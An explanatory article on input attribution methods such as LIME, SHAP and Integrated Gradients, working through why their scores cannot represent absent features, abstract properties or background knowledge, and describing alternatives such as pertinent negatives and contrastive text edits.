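# Why input attribution cannot express concepts outside the input, and what the alternatives achieve

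## What input attribution does, and what counts as outside the input

Input attribution is a family of methods for explaining why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Each method scores every part of one input, such as a sentence or a photograph, by its contribution to the output. The best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which date from 2016 and 2017. Users usually see the scores as coloured highlights on the words or image regions that scored highest.

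A highlight's explanation vocabulary, the set of things it can refer to, contains only the parts of one input, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of a photograph. A model may respond to other things, such as a missing word or the tone of a whole paragraph. Researchers have built explanations with larger vocabularies to cover such cases. Whether these explanations describe the model more accurately, and whether they help people more, are separate questions.

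### Inputs, outputs and the layers between

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Successive layers convert the embeddings into further lists of numbers, called hidden activations. The last layer outputs a probability for each label if the model is a classifier, or for each possible next token if it writes text. Image models process pixels in much the same way.

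*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) defines input attribution as a method that takes input tokens and an output and returns how strongly each token contributed to that output. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the term instead of the older "feature attribution" because "feature" is an odd name for a stretch of text. The system it describes can score words, phrases or whole sentences, but all of these still come from the input.

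### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which varies the input many times and records how the output changes. For a text, LIME represents the input as a row of ones, one for each distinct word. It makes copies with some of the ones switched to zero, which deletes those words, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results and uses the weight for each word as that word's score.

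Call the model $f$, a perturbed text $z$, its row of ones and zeros $z'$, and the weights $w$. LIME looks for the $w$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-w\cdot z'\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the distance between the copy and the original input $x$, so closer copies count for more, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly that weighting falls with distance. At most $K$ words can have nonzero weights, which keeps the explanation short. For photographs, the pieces are "super-pixels", patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and setting one to zero greys it out.

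### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players are the parts of the input and the payout is the model's output. To score one word, SHAP takes a group of the other words (a coalition), asks how much the output changes when the word joins, and averages the answer over all coalitions:

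$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all parts. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. $f_x(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the parts in $S$ are known, so when $S$ is empty it is the model's average prediction. The scores add up to the actual output minus that average.

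Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0.5 for no words, 0.4 for "not" alone, 0.9 for "good" alone and 0.1 for "not good". Adding "good" raises the output by 0.4 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.3 when it comes second, so its SHAP score is the average, 0.05. The same calculation gives "not" a score of −0.45. The two scores sum to −0.40, the whole change from 0.5 to 0.1. In the model, "not" reverses the effect of "good", but SHAP has to divide that reversal between two separate scores.

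The number of coalitions doubles with every added word, so software estimates the scores from a sample of coalitions. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression gives the same scores as their formula if a particular weighting replaces its distance weighting.

### Integrated Gradients

LIME and SHAP treat the model as a black box, while Integrated Gradients uses its internals, a contrast that *Learning to Explain* (2026) draws in its survey of current methods. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline, an input that stands for "no information". For photographs they use a black image, and for text a sequence whose embeddings are all zero. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$. At each point it measures the gradient, which is how fast the output $F$ changes as each input number changes,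 and adds these up:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral. The scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. Each token's embedding has many numbers, and adding their scores gives one score for the token.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients both account for the full change in output, but they can divide it differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input. Along that line $x_1$ is the smaller number, so only $x_1$ affects the output and it gets all the credit. A Shapley calculation of the kind SHAP uses changes one number at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever number changes last raises the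 output from 0 to 1, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

### Three highlights for one sentence

Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, a software library for comparing attribution methods, ran all three on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" The sentiment model gave it a 0.92 probability of being positive, although most readers would take it as a joke at the film's expense. (One sentence in the paper describes the error the other way round, but the printed probabilities are clear.) These are the scores for the "positive" label:

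| Token | SHAP | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | −0.15 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.10 |

The Integrated Gradients column uses the version that multiplies by the input, as in the formula above. Highlighting every word that scores above 0.1 would mark "Great", "movie" and "great" for SHAP, only "nap" for LIME, and nothing for Integrated Gradients. Attanasio and colleagues trusted SHAP most here, based on deletion tests, and concluded that the word "great" pushes this model towards "positive" whatever the context.

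None of the scores represents irony. That may not matter for this model, which seems to have failed to detect the irony and perhaps did not represent it at all. But if a better model detected it, input attribution would still score only the same seven parts of the input, with no score for irony.

### Four things that can lie outside the input

**Absent features.** If a landlord rejects an applicant because no reference came with the form, nothing written on the form is the reason. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes the same problem in image classifiers. If a classifier supports a class because some concept is absent, images of that class will typically lack the concept, so attributions for that class on those images cannot show it. SHAP always gives a feature that is missing from the input a score of zero, a property that Lundberg and Lee call missingness. But whether a feature counts as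 absent depends on how the input was recorded. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME lists "no fatigue" as evidence against flu. It can do so if the patient's record has a field for fatigue, because the field is there even when the symptom is not. If the input were a doctor's note that never mentioned fatigue, LIME would have no fatigue feature to score.

**Abstract properties** may not belong to any particular part of the input. An email can be cold even if every word in it is polite. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, they acknowledged that the presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint belongs to all the patches equally. *Hide and Seek* (2026) presents a method that scores concepts, meaning properties that people can recognise across many inputs, by masking them in images. It cannot score lighting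 or happiness, because neither occupies a region that one could mask. Even when a property has a location, attribution can be ambiguous. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) argues that attribution shows which region a model relies on but leaves people to guess what the model detects there. A highlight on a zebra's flank could mean stripes, high contrast, or the curve of the body.

Reasoning can depend on an intermediate fact that is not in the input. A friend writes that she left home at nine and that the drive to the station takes two hours. You conclude that she will miss the 10:30 train because you have worked out that she arrives at eleven, which is not in her message. Language models seem to take such steps too. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, a model seems to infer Texas first. Ye and colleagues studied a case where the unstated step is a rule.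 They gave language models a list of examples in which, say, two letters became four. Those examples fit both "add two letters" and "double the letters", and one further example showed which rule was right. The rule had no token of its own, so they tested only whether attribution could identify the decisive example. No method did so consistently across tasks and models, and Integrated Gradients often did worse than the size of the gradient alone. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, had said in 2017 that it did not address the logic the network uses.

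**Background knowledge.** A model's output can depend on knowledge that isn't in its input. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a model summarising a news article wrote "motorway" for the article's "M54". The attribution scores correctly pointed to "M54", but they couldn't show that the model already knew the M54 was a motorway.

These categories overlap. Getting from Dallas to Texas takes geography that the model learned in training, so the case involves both an intermediate fact and background knowledge. The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. For absent features, one can change the baseline, give the absence its own slot, or compare the input with others that have the feature. Abstract properties require a vocabulary of concepts, which researchers often look for as directions in the hidden activations. Finding an intermediate fact requires reading the hidden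 activations and then, preferably, swapping the fact for another to see whether the output changes to match. Background knowledge is easiest to state in a sentence, though the sentence may cite knowledge the model never used. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds another method, which traces a piece of output to the training data.

### Highlights and free-text explanations

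The distinction between marking words and writing sentences was standard by 2021. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations for language tasks and sorts the explanations into three classes. Highlights are subsets of the input. Free-text explanations are ordinary sentences that may use any words. Structured explanations fall between the two. They are sentences written under constraints, such as a chain of facts that leads to the answer to a science question.

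One of their examples shows what free text can add to a highlight. The task is to decide whether two sentences are compatible. One reads "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track", the other "A white race dog runs around his yard", and the correct label is "contradiction". A highlight can mark "track" and "yard", but the free-text explanation, "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", supplies the background knowledge that makes the two words conflict. However, people wrote most of these explanations, and did so to justify the correct label, so the example shows what free text can express but is not evidence about what any model computed.

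The classification has since moved towards text that models write themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) covers highlights, natural language explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Some highlight methods now also score pairs of tokens or spans, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it. These scores can show that two words matter together, which would have helped with "not good" above, but both members of the pair still come from the input.

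### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, two standards that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Sun adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal, such as making a more accurate decision.

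An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a model trained on human-written explanations to justify another model's decisions will learn to write the kind of thing people say, but nothing makes its justifications match what the other model did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge shown a prediction that a defendant will reoffend could mistake such a justification for the predicting model's real reasons.

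In the opposite case, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on test posts. LIME's highlight for one post marked "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words are an absurd basis for classing a text as atheist, but the classifier probably did rely on them. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. When the researchers removed many such features by hand, accuracy on the newsgroup posts fell to 88.6%, but accuracy on a separate collection of web pages about religion rose from 57.3% to 69.0%. The highlight was therefore implausible, apparently faithful, and useful to anyone deciding whether to deploy the classifier.

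Usefulness does not require faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Conversely, a printout of every weight in a large linear model is perfectly faithful but of little use to most readers, who cannot take in thousands of numbers.

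This makes user studies hard to read as evidence of faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that called any animal on snow a wolf, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Ten students trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's highlights and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no control group that looked at the predictions twice without the highlights. Still, the researchers had planted the flaw and knew that snow was the right answer, so the highlights were useful and right on that point. LIME could highlight snow because it fills patches of a photograph, but it could not have singled out a sepia tint, which covers the whole image.

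When there is no planted flaw to find, researchers usually test faithfulness by deleting words. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the highest-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words are kept. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) asked why anyone should use LIME or SHAP if these tests define a good explanation, since a computer can search directly for the word scores that do best on them. On a sentiment classifier, their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for SHAP and 0.525 for Integrated Gradients. But the search only considers lists with exactly one number per input word, and the tests only delete or keep those words, so even a perfect result could not represent anything outside the sentence.

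## What the formulas imply about absent features

Input attribution compares the real input with altered versions of it. If a word is missing from the real input and all the altered versions, the comparison cannot show what difference the word would have made. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all have this limit in their usual form, though it comes from a different part of each formula.

A very small model is enough to show how. Suppose a shop scores customer messages for satisfaction with

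$$f=1+2a-3r$$

where $a$ is 1 if the message contains "arrived" and 0 if it doesn't, and $r$ does the same for "refund". A customer writes "My parcel arrived on Tuesday", and the model outputs 3. If she had mentioned a refund as well, the output would have been 0. The missing "refund" therefore makes a difference of 3, while "arrived" makes a difference of only 2.

### How "refund" drops out

LIME gives weights only to words in the message, so "refund" gets none. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) explains that LIME's altered copies of the message lose words but never gain any. Since $r$ is 0 in every copy, LIME fits a line to $1+2a$ and gives "arrived" a weight of about 2. The result would be the same if the −3 in the model were −300 or +300.

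LIME's explanation would also seem to fit this model perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using the altered copies to estimate how faithful an explanation is, by checking how well LIME's linear model matches the real outputs. Here the match is exact, because no copy contains the word that would make the two differ.

Even the weights on words that are present need careful interpretation. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) leaves open whether LIME always gives zero weight to a word that the model ignores, although a proof exists that it does so for ignored features in tabular data.

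With SHAP, one could try giving "refund" its own switch. Lundberg and Lee describe how this works when the input is a set of word counts: setting a word's switch to one restores its original count, and setting it to zero makes the count zero. The original count of "refund" is already zero, so both settings produce the same message. Adding "refund" to a coalition therefore changes nothing, and its SHAP score, which averages the effects of adding it, is zero.

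The missingness property makes this a rule. If $x'_i$ is the setting of switch $i$ for the original input and $\phi_i$ is the score, then

$$x'_i=0\;\Rightarrow\;\phi_i=0$$

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up the output satisfies missingness and two other conditions. The first is that the scores add up to the full output. The second is that a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition. The proof starts from a given set of switches, so it does not show which features should have a switch or what turning one off should do to the input.

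Integrated Gradients comes closer to detecting the missing word "refund", since its gradient is −3 at every point on the path from the baseline to the input. The method then multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, $x_i-x'_i$, where $x'_i$ is the baseline value, not an on/off switch. If neither the input nor the baseline contains "refund", this difference is 0, so the score is also 0.

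*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) calls these two quantities sensitivity and saliency. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input would change the output. Integrated Gradients measures saliency, which is how much the actual input contributed to the output. In the example, "refund" has a sensitivity of −3 and a saliency of zero. One could report the sensitivity instead, but only because this model has an input slot for "refund". A language model's input slots are positions in a sequence of tokens, so a word that isn't in the sequence has no slot and therefore no gradient.

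### Changing the baseline

The score for "refund" stops being zero if the baseline contains the word. For a linear model like this one, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each feature its coefficient times the difference between its actual value and its baseline value. With SHAP the baseline is usually a set of background messages, so the baseline value is the share of those messages that contain the word. (This assumes that the words occur independently.)

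| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score for "arrived" | Score for "refund" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only "refund" | −2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Background messages, 50% with "arrived" and 20% with "refund" | 1.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

In each row the scores add up to the model's output of 3 minus its output at the baseline. In the last row, "refund" scores $-3\times(0-0.2)=0.6$. (Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models prints the starting value as the constant term, which is 1 here. The sum only works if the starting value is the average output, 1.4, as in their general definition.)

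The score of 0.6 does not violate missingness, because the switch now records whether the value of $r$ is known. For the real message, the value is known to be 0.

All three rows are correct, but each uses a different baseline. If the baseline is an empty message, the lack of "refund" explains none of the difference, because an empty message lacks it too. If the baseline is a message that only mentions a refund, the lack of "refund" explains 3 points. If it is an average message, the figure is 0.6, because most messages don't mention refunds.

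Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by noting that people assign blame by imagining the cause absent and asking what would have changed. When the cause is itself an absence, the equivalent step is to imagine the feature present. However, they recommend that the baseline "convey a complete absence of signal", so that the attributions reflect only properties of the input. This suits someone who wants to know which parts of a photograph look like a boat, but it rules out credit for anything the photograph lacks. It can also deny credit to features that are present. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores zero, including those in the feathers of a crow that the model recognises by its colour.

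Background data can also shift credit for an absent word onto a present one. Suppose the message had ended with "thanks", which doesn't affect the model's output, and customers who write "thanks" never write "refund". SHAP, as originally defined, computes the expected output given the words known so far. Learning that the message contains "thanks" rules out "refund" and raises the expected output by 0.6. Learning that the message lacks "refund" has the same effect. Whichever fact comes first gets the full 0.6, and SHAP averages over both orders, so each gets 0.3. A reader would then see an irrelevant word highlighted. Most software avoids this by filling in unknown words as if they were independent of the known ones.

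So the formulas can give an absent feature a score, but only if someone includes it as an input variable and chooses a baseline in which it is present.

### Why nobody lists every absent feature

Absent features are easy to handle in a form with twenty fields, because every empty field is already part of the input. They are much harder to handle in ordinary text. A twenty-word message leaves out at least 49,980 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Adding one word in any of 21 places gives about a million possible messages. There are also 2.5 billion possible two-word phrases, and a customer could ask for a refund without using the word "refund" ("I'd like my money back").

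A baseline containing every absent word at once would be gibberish, and the model's output on gibberish is weak evidence of how it processes messages. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar worry about Shapley methods, which run the model on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in its training data.

Averaging over real messages avoids the gibberish but gives the absence of a rare word a score close to zero. If one message in a thousand mentioned a refund, the SHAP score for the word's absence would be 0.003, even though adding the word would lower the output by 3. In a model with thousands of word slots, a list of absent words ranked by SHAP score would therefore favour common words over rare words with large effects.

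In natural images, it isn't clear what the slots for absent features would be. Every pixel has a value, so no pixel is absent in the way that the word "refund" is. A missing wheel could have appeared in many places, sizes and colours, and each version would change a different set of pixels. Some methods therefore search for a single addition that would change the prediction (a pertinent negative), or run attribution on inputs from other classes (non-target attribution). Others use concepts found in the model's hidden activations (latent concepts) as the features.

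### Bigger pieces of the same input

Some newer methods, such as MExGen (Monteiro Paes et al.), score units larger than tokens. ConceptX, a method for explaining language-model responses, scores "concepts", which are meaningful words from the prompt.

Grouping can make an explanation clearer. In the earlier "not good" example, a single switch for the phrase would get the whole −0.40, so there would be no need to divide it between the two words.

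But grouping words into phrases doesn't produce any new copies of the input, because a word-level method can already switch off every word in a phrase. Twenty words allow about a million copies, and five phrases made from them allow 32, all of which are among the million. If none of the million contains "refund", none of the 32 does either. ConceptX can also replace a word instead of deleting it, which gives a different comparison, but it still assigns the score to the original word.

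Bastings and Filippova see this as a limit on how much input attribution can express. They consider separate token weights an explanation "only in a very narrow sense". Scores for pairs of words help somewhat, but they doubt that anyone could fully understand a deep network's prediction from the input tokens alone. Their argument is about expressiveness in general, so it would apply even to a model that never responded to absent features.

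### Explaining "no tumour"

Sometimes a classifier's answer is that something is absent. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, ask what would explain a brain-scan classifier's answer of "no tumour". The tools they survey rank the pixels and build an explanation from the highest-ranked ones. A tumour can appear anywhere in the brain, so every pixel matters about equally to a negative answer and there is no obvious ranking.

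They propose using a causal definition of explanation that Halpern published in 2016. Under this definition, an explanation is a minimal set of pixels, with their actual values, that passes two tests:

- **Sufficiency:** across the images under consideration, setting these pixels to these values is very likely to give "no tumour".
- **Necessity:** in most of those images that have these pixel values and get the answer "no tumour", at least one of the pixels belongs to a minimal set of pixels that one could change to get "tumour".

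Applied to scans from the general population, the definition gives the silly result that a single dark pixel can count as the explanation. Tumours are so rare that nearly any pixel passes the sufficiency test by itself. If the pixel is light in another scan where it forms part of a tumour, changing it together with the rest of that tumour would usually change the answer, so it also passes the necessity test.

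Chockler and Halpern apply the same definition to scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, and they require both probabilities to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites, with values that make a tumour there very unlikely. If doctors know how small a tumour can be, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that would also work.

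The choice of images has much the same role here as the baseline in SHAP. The proposal also shows that pixels in the input can explain an absence if the explanation cites enough of them together. But it works partly because "tumour" is one of the classifier's labels, so the reader already knows what is missing. If a classifier labelled something a boat partly because it had no wheels, the reader would have to work out from a list of pixels that the missing wheels mattered. Chockler and Halpern did not test the proposal on a real classifier, and they note that the full definition may be harder to compute.

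### Scores do not show what a change would do

Even if an absent feature gets a slot and a sensible baseline, its score may be a poor guide to what would happen if the feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness is the adding-up property described earlier. A method is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

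Suppose two loan models use only income. Both give a 20% chance of approval at an income of zero and a 60% chance at £50,000. Just above £50,000, the chance of approval rises with income in the first model and falls in the second. With zero as the baseline, completeness requires the attribution method to give income a score of 0.4 at £50,000 in both models. An applicant who earns £50,000 therefore cannot tell from the score whether a pay rise would help.

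The proof generalises this. Choose any behaviour near the input and any score. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to build a model with both, by bending it in places away from the input where the baseline still has some weight. They then treat the user's question as a test between two possible behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls". If the user relies only on the scores, then

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

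Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the test correctly recognises each of the two behaviours, in the worst case over all models that show that behaviour. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both, so it reaches this limit.

The theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
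2. The possible models include ones that behave in the chosen way nearby and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.

The satisfaction model meets neither assumption, because its features are on or off and it is linear. The theorem also covers only the version of SHAP that fills in unknown features independently, though most software uses that version.

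A worst case might never come up in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a simple family of one-variable curves, they proved that the sign of the score would be wrong about the direction of change at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested whether the scores could be used to tell which way to move a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was near chance on images. Changing the baseline for Integrated Gradients affected the results, but both baselines were often close to chance, and they saw no way to know the right one in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

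Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials that read scores this way, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on many altered inputs to find out. In one of their examples, with ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where the model is sensitive, with no false alarms. For the shop's model, a single run with "refund" added would be enough.

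### What counts as input when a model writes

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for such a model have no fixed meaning until someone specifies the question. The paper's "contract" does this with five items: the number being explained (such as a probability), what stays fixed, which output is in question, how the model generates text, and which features can receive a score.

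In one example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct, but only the second shows which English word "noir" translates.

Nguyen measured how much this matters by running Integrated Gradients on answers to 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive attribution, the model's own answer so far received 29% of the total, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the rest. When only prompt tokens could receive it, about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed. He warns against the "self-attribution fallacy" of concluding from high scores on the model's own words that the prompt hardly mattered. Someone tracing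 an invented fact in a summary could, in this way, wrongly rule out the source document as its cause.

Eligibility also affects which reasoning steps can get a score. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers "Austin", then "Texas" is a token and can be highlighted, but no such token exists if the model answers "Austin" straight away. Nguyen's framework allows features beyond the text by including stages of the generation process. But it is a way of stating the question, so someone still has to find or define any feature that isn't already a token or a stage.

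His experiments also show that the impossibility theorem doesn't always apply to Integrated Gradients. The model he used is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The choice of sub-networks can change abruptly as the method moves from the baseline to the input, and gradients don't capture those changes. Even with 200 steps, the sum of the scores typically differed from the real change in output by 47%, so the method lacks the completeness that the theorem assumes. The scores were still somewhat informative, since on 91% of the tokens tested, deleting the highest-scoring tokens did more damage than deleting tokens in random order.

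### A highlight is easy to check

One advantage of limiting attribution to the input is that a reader can delete a highlighted word and run the model again. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a model that sorts questions by type, it highlighted the name "charles" as a cue for a yes/no question, which a reader can test by changing the name.

In a model that predicts how molecules behave, researchers noticed that several atoms had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This happened because a flaw in the network's design made it treat atoms of the same type alike if they had the same number of each kind of bond. The highlight did not identify the flaw, but it helped the researchers work out where to look.

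Bastings and Filippova defend input attribution for developers who want to know which tokens mattered to a prediction. They prefer it to attention weights because attribution methods typically cover the whole computation from input to output. Attention weights measure how much a model uses each token's representation at one point in the computation, and by then that representation may already include information from other tokens.

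A tester can check an explanation that names an absent word too, by adding the word, but has to decide where to put it and what to write around it. An explanation such as "the customer sounds satisfied" is even harder to test, because many edits could make her sound less satisfied, and each would also change other things.

In a deletion test, the output may change simply because the altered input looks unlike anything in the training data, as both Sundararajan and colleagues and Bastings and Filippova point out. A highlight can also pass the test while leaving out the most important fact. If the shop deletes "arrived" from the customer's message, the output falls from 3 to 1, exactly as the score of 2 predicts, but the result doesn't show that the output also depends on refunds.

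## Methods that name what is missing, tested on constructed models

Adding "refund" to the customer's message would show that the shop's model responds to that word, but someone has to think of trying it. Several methods automate the search.

It is hard to check what these methods find in a large network because nobody has a full list of what the network responds to. Researchers have therefore also tested the methods on tiny networks whose workings they know and on networks they trained on deliberately flawed data.

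### Pertinent negatives

*Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever. These symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the patient has no sputum or chills, so the diagnosis is flu. In medicine, the absent symptoms are called pertinent negatives and the present ones pertinent positives.

The contrastive explanations method (CEM) explains a neural network's classification using pertinent positives and pertinent negatives. A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that would get the same label by itself. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the label. For one handwritten 3, CEM's pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would make the network classify the digit as a 5.

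To find a pertinent negative for an input $x_0$, CEM searches for the addition $\delta$ that minimises

$$c\,f(x_0,\delta)+\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1+\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+\gamma\lVert x_0+\delta-\text{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

$$f(x_0,\delta)=\max\Bigl\{[\text{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_{t_0}-\max_{i\neq t_0}[\text{Pred}(x_0+\delta)]_i,\;-\kappa\Bigr\}$$

Here $f$ is the score of the original label $t_0$ minus the highest score among the other labels, so it stays positive until the label changes. It has a floor of $-\kappa$, so the search gains nothing by increasing the new label's lead over the original beyond $\kappa$. The two terms after $f$ keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It rebuilds digits well and other images badly, so the last term penalises additions that don't look like handwriting.

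The search takes 1,000 small steps. After each step, it moves every entry of $\delta$ towards zero by a fixed amount, which sets the smallest entries to zero. CEM repeats the search with other values of $c$ and keeps the smallest addition that changed the label. This resembles an adversarial attack, which looks for tiny changes that make a network misclassify an input, except that CEM may only add to the image. For pertinent positives, CEM uses a similar objective but keeps only pixels already in the image.

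Suppose the shop labels a message "satisfied" if its score is above 1. Adding "refund" lowers the score from 3 to 0, so "refund" is a pertinent negative. This is true however rare the word is in other messages, although rarity would have shrunk its SHAP score.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also applied CEM to a network that rates invoices as low, medium or high risk. For one high-risk invoice, the missing features that CEM named as pertinent negatives were the vendor's registration with the company and a standard business number. Experts reviewed 45 invoices and accepted CEM's pertinent negatives 94.7% of the time. They accepted its pertinent positives 90.3% of the time, compared with 86.6% for LIME, a difference of less than two invoices. The experts could confirm that registration ought to lower the risk but not that the network used it, so they were judging plausibility.

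The evidence for faithfulness is more direct. Adding the pertinent negatives changed the label every time, on the digits, the invoices and a set of brain scans. But CEM only keeps additions that change the label, so this result mainly shows that the search always found one. Each addition does change the model's label, though it may be one of many that would. Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to help most when two classes are close, as with flu and pneumonia. A microwave and an aeroplane differ in so many ways that a list of the differences would overwhelm the reader.

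### When black does not mean absent

The invoices have a field for each warning sign, and the digit images have a black pixel wherever there is no ink, so both kinds of input can show that something is missing. A black pixel in a photograph doesn't reliably show this, because it could be part of a tyre or a cat.

Dhurandhar and colleagues suggested treating the most common pixel value in a colour image as "no signal". *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions* (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by much the same team, explains why that fails. If a dark object stands against a bright background, raising its pixel values makes it fade into the background. The method would count this as adding something, although a person would say the object had gone.

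They define addition through concepts instead. For photographs of faces, they train a classifier $g_i$ for each of a list of attributes, such as lipstick or hair colour. They then use an image generator to search for a realistic face $x$ that the model labels differently, with a penalty of

$$\gamma\sum_i\max\{g_i(x_0)-g_i(x),\,0\}$$

The penalty is positive only when an attribute becomes weaker, so the search tends to add attributes rather than weaken existing ones. Other terms keep the number of additions small and the new face close to the original.

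This gives the explanation a larger vocabulary than pixels, but that vocabulary is still a fixed list. If the list includes glasses but not earrings, no explanation can mention earrings. The penalty discourages deletions without forbidding them, and the generator could also change something that isn't on the list.

Tables of numbers have a similar problem. *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) uses a version of CEM that needs a "base value" for each feature, which is the feature's least interesting value. The user can choose it or default to the median. If the base value for body temperature is 37°C, a fever counts as present and a normal temperature as absent, but if it is zero, every patient's temperature counts as present. This choice matters in the same way as the choice of baseline in SHAP.

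### Editing a text until the prediction changes

Most words would make no sense if inserted at an arbitrary point in a text. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, use a second language model, the editor, to propose words that fit. They train it on texts with some spans blanked out and the correct or predicted label written in front, so it learns to fill the gaps with words that suit the label.

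To explain a prediction, MiCE blanks out part of the text, writes a rival label in front, and has its editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways. It tries several amounts of blanking, up to 55% of the text, to find a small amount that changes the model's prediction. If no version does, it edits the three most promising ones again, for up to three rounds.

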